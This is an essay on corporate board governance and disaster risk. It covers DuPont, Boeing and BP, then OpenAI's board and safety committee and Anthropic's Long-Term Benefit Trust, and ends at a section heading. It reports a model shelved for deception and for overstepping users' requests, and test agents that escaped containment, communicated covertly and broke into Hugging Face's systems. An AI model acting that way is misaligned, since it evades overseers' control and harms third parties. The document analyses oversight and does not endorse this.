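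For the argument to hold, directors would also have to estimate how their decisions affect thousands of other companies, and accept a lower share price at their own as a result. But their pay, chances of re-election and legal duties all relate to their own company. Large index funds could press them to consider effects on other companies, but fund managers would first need to know about the danger, and DuPont's investors knew no more about PFOA than its neighbors did.

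### Why disasters are hard to study

Even a large effect of independence on disasters would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose a disaster strikes one company in 1,000 each year, and having an independent board halves the risk to one in 2,000. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there. The number of company-years they need in each group is

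n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly risk of a disaster without an independent board (0.001), p₂ is the risk with one (0.0005), and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The formula gives about 47,000 company-years for each group. Companies with independent boards would have about 24 disasters in that time, and those without would have about 47.

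Collecting this much data would take 188 years if half of the S&P 500 had independent boards and half did not. But nearly all of these companies have an independent majority, so there are few others to compare them with. Independence has small effects elsewhere, so a cut in risk of a fifth seems more plausible than a half, and detecting it would take about 350,000 company-years in each group.

Minor accidents are much easier to study. If 10% of companies had one each year and independence halved that rate, about 430 company-years in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But boards that are good at preventing minor accidents may not be good at preventing disasters, since handrails and safety boots reduce injuries but don't stop a tank from overflowing with fuel. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by the former secretary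 of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for a sign that its refineries were safe.

A company's own record isn't much help either, because a company with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one.

Case studies fill some of this gap because they can show exactly where a warning stopped being passed on, but they mostly cover failures. There are no cases of a kind of disaster that has never happened, so any conclusion about boards has to rely on an analogy with more familiar dangers.

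### Which findings might apply to a new kind of disaster

Findings about how boards work are the most likely to carry over, because directors must hear of a danger before they can act on it, whoever it threatens. Executives controlled what directors heard at Boeing, Silicon Valley Bank and the Countess of Chester Hospital, though the harms were very different. A reporting line that executives can't cut off should therefore help with new dangers too.

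People outside the company can also be a source of information. John, Lee and Oh (2018), in *The information value of corporate social responsibility*, add them to Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards. When the chief executive won't share information, the board can spend money on good relations with workers, customers or neighbors, who may then provide it. Owners can then make the board more independent, because it relies less on the chief executive. In data on US companies from 1999 to 2013, board independence and CSR ratings were most strongly correlated at companies that outsiders find hard to understand, as the model predicts.

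At Nike, an independent director, Jill Ker Conway, set up a corporate responsibility committee in 2001. The committee talked to employees, commissioned studies of the factories that made Nike's shoes, and traced the causes of excessive overtime there. Nike's executives said that the board's discussions of factory labor began to make progress only once the committee existed. At DuPont, the farmers whose cattle were dying had complained to the company and to local regulators before they sued, and a board committee that read such complaints might have asked whether the water was contaminated.

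Better reporting can't reveal a danger that nobody has recognized. In the earlier example of a product with a 10% chance of being dangerous, suppose the executives are completely honest but recognize only one danger in ten. Out of 1,000 products, the board would hear about 10 of the 100 dangerous ones. Of the 990 it heard nothing about, 90, or about 9%, would be dangerous. The executives' silence would therefore be very weak evidence of safety, however much they trusted the board. When a technology is unfamiliar, the board has to pay people to look for dangers as well as make sure that reports reach it. DuPont's managers instead decided against further studies of PFOA.

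Findings about who chooses directors and how much attention directors can give should also carry over, at least in part. A director who owes the seat to the chief executive has the same reason to keep quiet about a risk to the public as about a bad acquisition. The environmental ratings that De Villiers and colleagues studied are consistent with this. A director with too many other commitments will have less time for any subject, and a subject left off the agenda, as safety was at Boeing, may get none.

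The average effects of board independence on returns, volatility and share price crashes are a much poorer guide to harm outside the company. They measure losses to investors, who lost little from PFOA for decades. A board that steadied DuPont's profits in the 1990s would have scored well on all these measures while the chemical built up in people's blood.

The findings on directors' shareholdings could imply either less or more harm to people outside the company. Giving directors shares might make them better at preventing a crash like Boeing's, which cost shareholders billions, but less willing to pay for an incinerator like the one DuPont rejected.

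Boards can also learn from familiar disasters. Boeing's directors created their safety committee within a year of the first crash, under pressure from regulators, courts and the victims' families. This kind of correction works only if those institutions, and most of the people they protect, survive the first disaster.

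## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tried to avoid the kind of conflict seen at DuPont, where managers worked for shareholders who stood to gain from pollution, by putting a charity in control of its business. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

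### The original design

By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit company in which investors and employees could hold stakes. The nonprofit's board controlled this company. OpenAI capped investors' profits, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the company at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

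These financial rules were much stricter than those of the stock exchanges, which let a director own any number of shares, but the rules on independence from management were weaker in practice. By November 2023, three of the board's six members were executives: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat.

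### What the directors knew in 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner gave examples in a podcast interview the following year. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in 2022 that an internal safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

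Much of what the board learned later came from other executives. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever testified he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal. In an earlier deposition, he said he had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, and that autumn Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

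On this account, a friendly board delayed the warning by months, and it eventually reached the directors because a second executive was on the board. That fits the theory that insiders on a board reveal what a chief executive won't. Altman is now the only executive on OpenAI's boards, so no director is in the position Sutskever was in.

### How employees and investors reversed the decision

The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman. Four of the six, including Sutskever, voted to do so, and neither employees nor investors had a vote. But OpenAI depended on its employees, who could leave. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors resigned. Many of the signers also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees'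 shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The directors never told employees what Altman had concealed, which made it hard for anyone outside the boardroom to support them. They may have wanted to protect the executives who had spoken to them. But a board that relies on confidential warnings will often face this difficulty, and the directors would have done better to prepare for it before announcing their decision.

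Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Even directors who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in, because if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building the same technology at a company that no charity controlled.

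### A breakdown in trust

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the review found a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had caused Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the review also found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not made removal necessary. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they were not ideal judges of whether he should have been removed.

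However, the former directors largely agree with the review about why Altman was dismissed. Toner said that those who voted for the dismissal could no longer believe what he told them. This still matters for safety, because directors who can't trust the chief executive's account of a safety review can't know whether a model is safe unless they can check for themselves.

More evidence emerged in spring 2026, when a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk came to trial. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves. Murati testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Under cross-examination, Altman said he believed he was trustworthy but was sure there had been times in his life when he had not told the truth, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand* (2026). The Piedmont Exedra reports that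 a former safety employee, an expert on nonprofit governance and one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). The verdict doesn't show whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, because the case wasn't about that.

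In a 2024 essay for *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley argued that a company's own governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments need to regulate AI.

### The 2025 settlement

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a 26% stake.

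The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing the plan. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that it was complying fully with the law, but it accepted 20 conditions before the two states agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The foundation keeps these powers as long as it holds a special class of shares. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell major assets.

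The most unusual condition is that, on safety and security, the company's board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This addresses a problem that better information alone could not have solved at DuPont.

The rule's effect depends on which decisions count as safety matters. Holding back a dangerous model presumably counts, but the company might treat the speed of training or the size of the monitoring team as an ordinary business question. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it makes this distinction.

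Several bodies now have some say over whether a model is safe enough.

| Who | Power over safety |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders | Assesses the risks and recommends safeguards |
| Chief executive, or someone he designates | Accepts or rejects the recommendations and decides on release |
| Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board | Can require more safeguards or halt a release |
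| Foundation's board | Can replace the company's directors |
| Attorneys general | Receive notice of important changes in governance |

The committee can halt a release even if the model meets all of OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information the company's directors regularly get.

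In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisages a "pretty active role" for the committee. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

### A charity with $190 billion at stake

The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, even if its directors own no shares themselves. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all the money bought new shares, the foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion.

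If shelving a model lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, or about $8.5 billion, the foundation would lose about $1.9 billion that it could have spent on medical research and other grants. The memorandum forbids directors to weigh shareholders' financial interests in a safety decision, and the foundation is a shareholder. But a director could sincerely believe that the grants serve the mission, and so count their loss as a reason to release the model. That temptation would be greatest when the model is most valuable. Danish foundations that own companies face the same tension, but a company such as a brewery is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

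The two boards also have nearly the same members. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted nine of the foundation's ten directors who also sat on the company's board. As foundation directors, they are supposed to check decisions they made or supervised as company directors. The memorandum requires them to take annual training in their duties to each board, which is a weak remedy for this conflict.

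Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have given out grants. But with so many directors on both boards, she says, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She adds that outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI is governed, because it has to publish so little.

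Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. Exchange rules would probably still count Vince as independent, because BNY takes in roughly $20 billion a year and could pay OpenAI about $400 million a year before reaching the 2% limit. Customers mainly want good models soon, which gives them no reason to favor either recklessness or delay.

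The states required a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set a one-year deadline. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

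Christiano is a strong choice by the standards of the research on expertise, because he knows the technology and takes catastrophic risk seriously. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and argues that governance is stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. He also advises the US government's center for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

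### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

The public record doesn't show who made the decision. Jain spoke for the company, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the choice to OpenAI as a whole. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls it a "seemingly unilateral decision" by OpenAI. Executives most likely decided through the normal release process. They may have consulted the committee, and they may have expected it to block the model anyway, but there is no public evidence that it ordered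 the halt.

Executives had also slowed an earlier Astra model in August. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, the company's highest risk level, and that its rules required better safeguards before development could continue at full speed (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

These decisions count in OpenAI's favor. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had a commercial cost, since it came a day before the company's developer conference and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But the decisions are evidence about OpenAI's executives more than its outside directors. Jackson welcomes the decision to shelve the model but objects that such decisions shouldn't be left to a private company, because competitors may be less careful and OpenAI may not always be this careful.

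The committee has used its power, though not publicly at the time. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said that nobody had pushed back.

This is better evidence of an active committee than most companies could offer, but it is hard to interpret because the public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or how many releases the committee approved without a delay. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for things they were willing to give.

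### Approval or objection

The default if the committee does nothing also matters. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. If the company can't release a model until the committee approves it, executives have to produce convincing evidence. In the experiments Harris and Raviv describe, uninformed outsiders with this kind of veto usually approved only good projects.

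OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on catastrophic risks, gives a different impression. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the safeguards that the Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions." If that means OpenAI can release a model unless the committee objects, the committee has to find any problem in time to object, and executives benefit if it doesn't. Kolter's reference to a final review suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the committee must approve a release first. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract between the foundation and the company. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

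### What the committee can find out

The power to halt releases cannot prevent harm that a model causes before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain's account describes several chances OpenAI's staff had to stop this. About 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Employees noticed some of these exchanges in May but didn't grasp their significance. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later.

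It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the attack. The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded better containment if it had known. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the investigation.

This looks like the problem at Boeing and the Countess of Chester Hospital, where warnings inside the organization reached the board late, in a milder form or not at all. The committee does have regular sources of information. OpenAI has said that the committee receives reports on technical assessments and meets representatives of the safety and security teams, but Altman is those representatives' boss. Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see is useful only if somebody has told the directors what they need to know, and Toner's experience suggests that this may not happen.

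The committee also seems to have little staff support. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and that the foundation is a grantmaking organization. Kolter led a four-person committee in late 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and all its members serve part-time.

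The memorandum offers a solution by requiring the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. A few engineers who reported to Kolter and had access to test records could have read the agents' messages themselves. They too might have missed the messages' significance, but they would have had no deadline to meet.

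One source of information inside OpenAI may have become weaker. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also describes several layers of safeguards that don't depend on directors, including isolated test environments, alignment tests and monitoring. If these safeguards work, the committee will have fewer emergencies to deal with, but it still needs its own way of finding out whether they work.

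### If Altman and the committee disagree

The foundation's directors can dismiss the company's board, but the two boards have mostly the same members. Everyone on the foundation's board except D'Angelo and Altman also counts as co-opted under Coles and colleagues' definition, since they joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. That measure is crude here, because Altman was not on the board that chose the first new directors after the crisis. Still, the current directors all know that most of the directors who dismissed him lost their board seats.

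The 2025 settlement doesn't stop employees from threatening to leave again. OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would add many investors with an interest in the outcome. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the foundation's special shares and the committee's contract will survive the sale.

The committee has an advantage over the 2023 board because it can threaten to delay a model, which is less drastic than firing Altman. A month's delay doesn't require finding a new chief executive, and employees are unlikely to resign over it. The committee can also justify a delay with test results, whereas the old board had to ask people to trust its judgment of Altman's character.

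The attorneys general could give the committee some outside support, much as regulators seem to have made directors more careful at banks that governments rescued. Members of the foundation's board must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and the state can take disputes over the memorandum to court. But bank supervisors have permanent staff who examine banks' records, while the memorandum only provides for hiring experts to review major changes such as a sale of the company. An attorney general who hears about AI safety mainly from OpenAI has the same information disadvantage as the directors.

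The biggest improvement in the design is therefore that outsiders now have a power they can realistically use, since the lack of one was the old design's most visible failure. The new design has not yet been tested publicly by a case in which Altman wants to release a profitable model and the committee refuses.

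## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, lets outsiders choose most of its directors through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and leave decisions about models to the directors. Their power is therefore less direct than that of OpenAI's safety committee, which can hold back a model.

Anthropic had to describe this arrangement to investors before it listed its shares. In November 2026 it completed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

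### The case for a different kind of shareholder

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that the general public, unlike customers, workers and suppliers, can't bargain with a company over the risks it imposes on them. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have little reason to put anyone else first. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but that status doesn't make directors accountable to the public. The trust was meant to add that accountability as "a different kind of stockholder".

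Anthropic did not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary business. As an example of a proper task for the trust, Anthropic cited ensuring that executives have an incentive to test new models carefully for catastrophic risks and keep them secure, rather than rush to be first to market.

This is a sensible response to the problem at DuPont, where even a well-informed board that cared only about shareholders might have chosen to pollute. But the trust's legal purpose only partly solves that problem. Trustees must ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" shareholders' financial interests with its mission and the interests of people it affects. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must consider only the mission in safety decisions. A trustee of Anthropic could lawfully accept some extra danger to the public in return for enough profit, and the wording doesn't define how much is enough.

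### The trust's share and the founders' share

Anthropic's October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of shares. The November 17 version, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), keeps essentially the same terms.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
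| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats through its Class T share, and the founders decide the other three through their Class F share. Public shareholders therefore can't elect a director the founders oppose.

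The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them. If all seven keep that pledge, they will together own about 2% of the company and still control 50.1% of general votes. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the public vote. That share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

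Founder control protects the trust by stopping a hostile investor from buying up shares and electing directors who want faster releases. But it also weakens the trust, because the founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair, whom the trust would most need to restrain. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

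### A majority that lasted a few weeks

Under the 2023 plan, the trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, points out that Anthropic announced this majority on April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

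That was well within the four-year limit. However, Anthropic raised a lot of money in those years, so the trust probably had the right to fill some of its seats long before it did.

The directors chosen by the trust lost their majority in May, when Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to the blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left the board with three directors chosen by the trust (Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft) and three others (the two Amodeis and the investor Yasmin Razavi).

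The empty seat matters because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, breaks ties. If the trust's directors all wanted to delay a model and the other three directors wanted to release it, a full board would vote four to three for the delay. With the seat empty, the vote would be three to three, and Amodei would decide.

The vacancy also makes it harder for the trust to use its power to remove directors. If it dismissed one of its three directors for siding too often with management, its remaining two would be outnumbered by the other three directors. To avoid this, the trustees would need a replacement ready on the day of the dismissal, yet they had gone more than four months without filling the existing vacancy. They may have been looking for an unusually good candidate, but a trust whose main power is choosing directors should have a list of candidates it could appoint quickly.

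The trust has also had vacancies. One of its five seats was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Of the original five trustees from 2023, only Neil Buddy Shah remains. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in the summer of 2026 and Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees had served for less than six months when the company went public.

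### Who can overrule the trust

The lawyers who drafted the trust explained in 2023 how others could change it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe three routes:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the board could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders could act alone, even if every trustee objected. The required majority would grow over time.

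Morley and his co-authors call the last route a failsafe that protects shareholders. A new kind of body with no owners or voters could prove incompetent, and somebody has to be able to fix it. But the failsafe would also let shareholders remove a trust that was doing its job and costing them money. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard law paper that rates Anthropic's design above OpenAI's, but notes that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

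The listing has since given the founders most of the general votes. After reading the prospectus closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them.

Founders and employees could easily end up on the same side, as Sam Altman and OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Anthropic's employees have equity plans, so a long delay to a valuable model could cost them money. The Class E shares also give them a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff could only threaten to leave. But the founders can't act alone under this rule. Employees who work on safety know more about the models than almost any outside investor, and they could block an attempt to weaken the trust if they trusted the trustees' judgment.

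For three years, outsiders could not check the trust's details. On October 7, loops complained that the trust agreement was still secret, along with a voting agreement that might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus on October 26, as one of 33 exhibits that Rijo lists. This was an improvement, though Anthropic made it only when it wanted to sell shares.

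The 2023 terms also limit who can sue the trustees. Delaware law lets this kind of trust specify who can enforce it, and the agreement named the company and groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. It did not give that right to people harmed by the company's models. If the trustees neglected the public, those able to sue would have the least reason to do so. By contrast, two attorneys general oversee OpenAI's foundation.

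### Trustees have no shares, but their directors may

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic's success, apart from whatever the trust pays them. Anthropic (2026) described them as independent of both management and investors when it announced Bernanke's appointment. The prospectus calls the trustees "financially disinterested" but does not use that phrase for the directors they elect.

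Anthropic's directors, not the trustees, vote on what the company does. In 2023 Anthropic observed that companies often pay directors in shares, which aligns their interests with those of shareholders. A director chosen by trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic can therefore still lose money when the share price falls.

If holding back a model lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, a director elected by the trust with $1 million in shares would lose $10,000. A founder with 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, would lose about $200 million.

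| Person | Value of shares | Loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee | None | None |
| Director elected by the trust | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Founder who has given away 80% | $4 billion | $40 million |
| Founder who has given away nothing | $20 billion | $200 million |

A loss of $10,000 is unlikely to sway someone as rich as Reed Hastings. Even so, research on ordinary companies suggests that directors with more stock serve shareholders better and other people slightly worse. The trust could easily remove any doubt about the influence of stock by choosing directors who agree to take a flat cash fee and own no shares. Some good candidates might decline, though Danish foundations pay their directors this way and the foundations' companies do well.

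### How much the trustees can find out

Morley and colleagues write that the trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can sometimes refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. These exceptions look reasonable, but a more serious limit is that trustees have to know what to ask for, as did the directors of Boeing and the non-executives at Chester, who also had rights to information.

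The trustees are also one step further from the models than the directors are, so the absence of a warning should reassure them even less. In the earlier example, 100 of every 1,000 products were dangerous, and executives warned the board about half of these. If the directors passed on half of those warnings, the trustees would receive 25. Of the 975 products they received no warning about, 75 (7.7%) would be dangerous, compared with about 5% for the board.

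Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify the trust before certain major actions, and loops gives two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Releasing a new model to customers or using it inside the company is different from transferring one. Notice of a transfer would not have helped with an incident like OpenAI's in July 2026, when models escaped during testing.

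The trustees seem to hear about some important releases. They reportedly advised Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, one of its most capable models. If so, this is the clearest sign so far that the trust has tried to influence a safety decision. But the trust can only advise on such decisions, and executives can easily follow advice they already agree with. There would be much better evidence of the trust's influence if Anthropic followed advice that its executives had first resisted.

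The board's safety and risk committee is closer to these decisions than the trust is. As at the banks, its value probably depends on how often it meets and who reports to it. If only the chief executive tells the committee about dangerous test results, it will learn only what the chief executive thinks it should know.

The right to ask for resources may be the most useful one the trustees have. They could use it to pay a few engineers to read test results and incident reports and answer only to the trust. Information would then reach the trustees directly from that team, instead of passing from engineers through executives and directors.

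### Governance experts or safety experts

The prospectus describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The first trustees, who included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, fit that description fairly well. None of the four trustees serving in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety.

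Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The criticism also applies to the directors the trust has chosen, since Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are best known for running large companies.

The criticism is largely fair, but the trustees' backgrounds have some relevance. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crisis and has studied how failing banks damage a whole economy. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security. Narasimhan comes from an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them. People with these backgrounds may be good at judging whether an executive is telling the truth, but they would find it harder to notice that a safety test was badly designed, or that a model had behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

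If experts mainly help a board pursue the goal it already has, the trust is a good place for them, because its members have no shares to protect. One seat is empty, so the trustees could restore some of the lost expertise by filling it.

### Who picks the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees have since chosen new members themselves, although they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. On his appointment, Fontaine mentioned his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the trust's team (Anthropic). The company cannot veto candidates, and it is reasonable for them to meet its leaders before joining, but candidates whom the founders dislike may not get far in the selection process.

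Every trustee and every director the trust has elected joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive, so all of them count as co-opted under the measure Coles and colleagues use for directors. The measure is misleading here in one important way, because an ordinary director needs management's goodwill to win another term, while a trustee serves for one year and needs the votes of the other trustees. Short terms also make it easy to drop a trustee who does no work or who keeps disagreeing with the rest.

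Morley and colleagues describe the design as balancing the trustees' independence against a close working relationship with the company. The models of friendly boards partly support this approach. Morley and colleagues think the balance is about right, but they were Anthropic's outside counsel for the trust, so a favorable view is to be expected.

Anthropic has more freedom than most listed companies over how it fills the rest of the board. Because the founders hold more than half of the general votes, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Such companies don't need a majority of independent directors, or nominating and pay committees made up only of independent directors. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on its nominating committee, which would not be allowed at most listed companies.

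Guo and Masulis's results suggest that a fully independent nominating committee makes a board tougher on the chief executive, but Anthropic's committee includes the chief executive's sister. Her seat matters least for the four directors whom the trust elects, unless the trust relies on the committee to suggest candidates.

### From trustee to executive

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). He left in August to become an executive at Anthropic.

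The exchange rules would not have prevented this even if they covered trustees. They disqualify recent employees, but they don't stop a director from taking a job at the company afterwards. A trustee can therefore have no financial stake in Anthropic today and still hope for a large one later.

If a trustee sees a 10% chance of a future job at Anthropic that would pay $10 million more than the alternatives, that hope is worth $1 million on average, as much as the shares of the director in the table. It may also be worse for independence than owning shares. A trustee with shares could gain from uncovering a problem early, because doing so may help the company do well and raise the shares' value. But getting the job depends on whether the executives like the trustee, who may therefore not want to ask them awkward questions.

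None of this shows that Cuéllar was lenient toward the company. He was a trustee for only about seven months, and there is no public evidence about how he voted or when anyone first raised the idea of a job. He had already announced that he would step down as head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, so he needed a new job anyway. People who care enough about AI to join the trust might also want to work at an AI company. He is one of at least five trustees who have left, and another, Christiano, went on to help oversee Anthropic's main competitor.

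The move matters more for the trustees who remain, because they now know that a job at the company is possible. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two or three years after they leave the trust would remove most of the temptation. It might put off some candidates, but probably not people like Bernanke, who are near the end of their careers.

### If the trust wants to stop something

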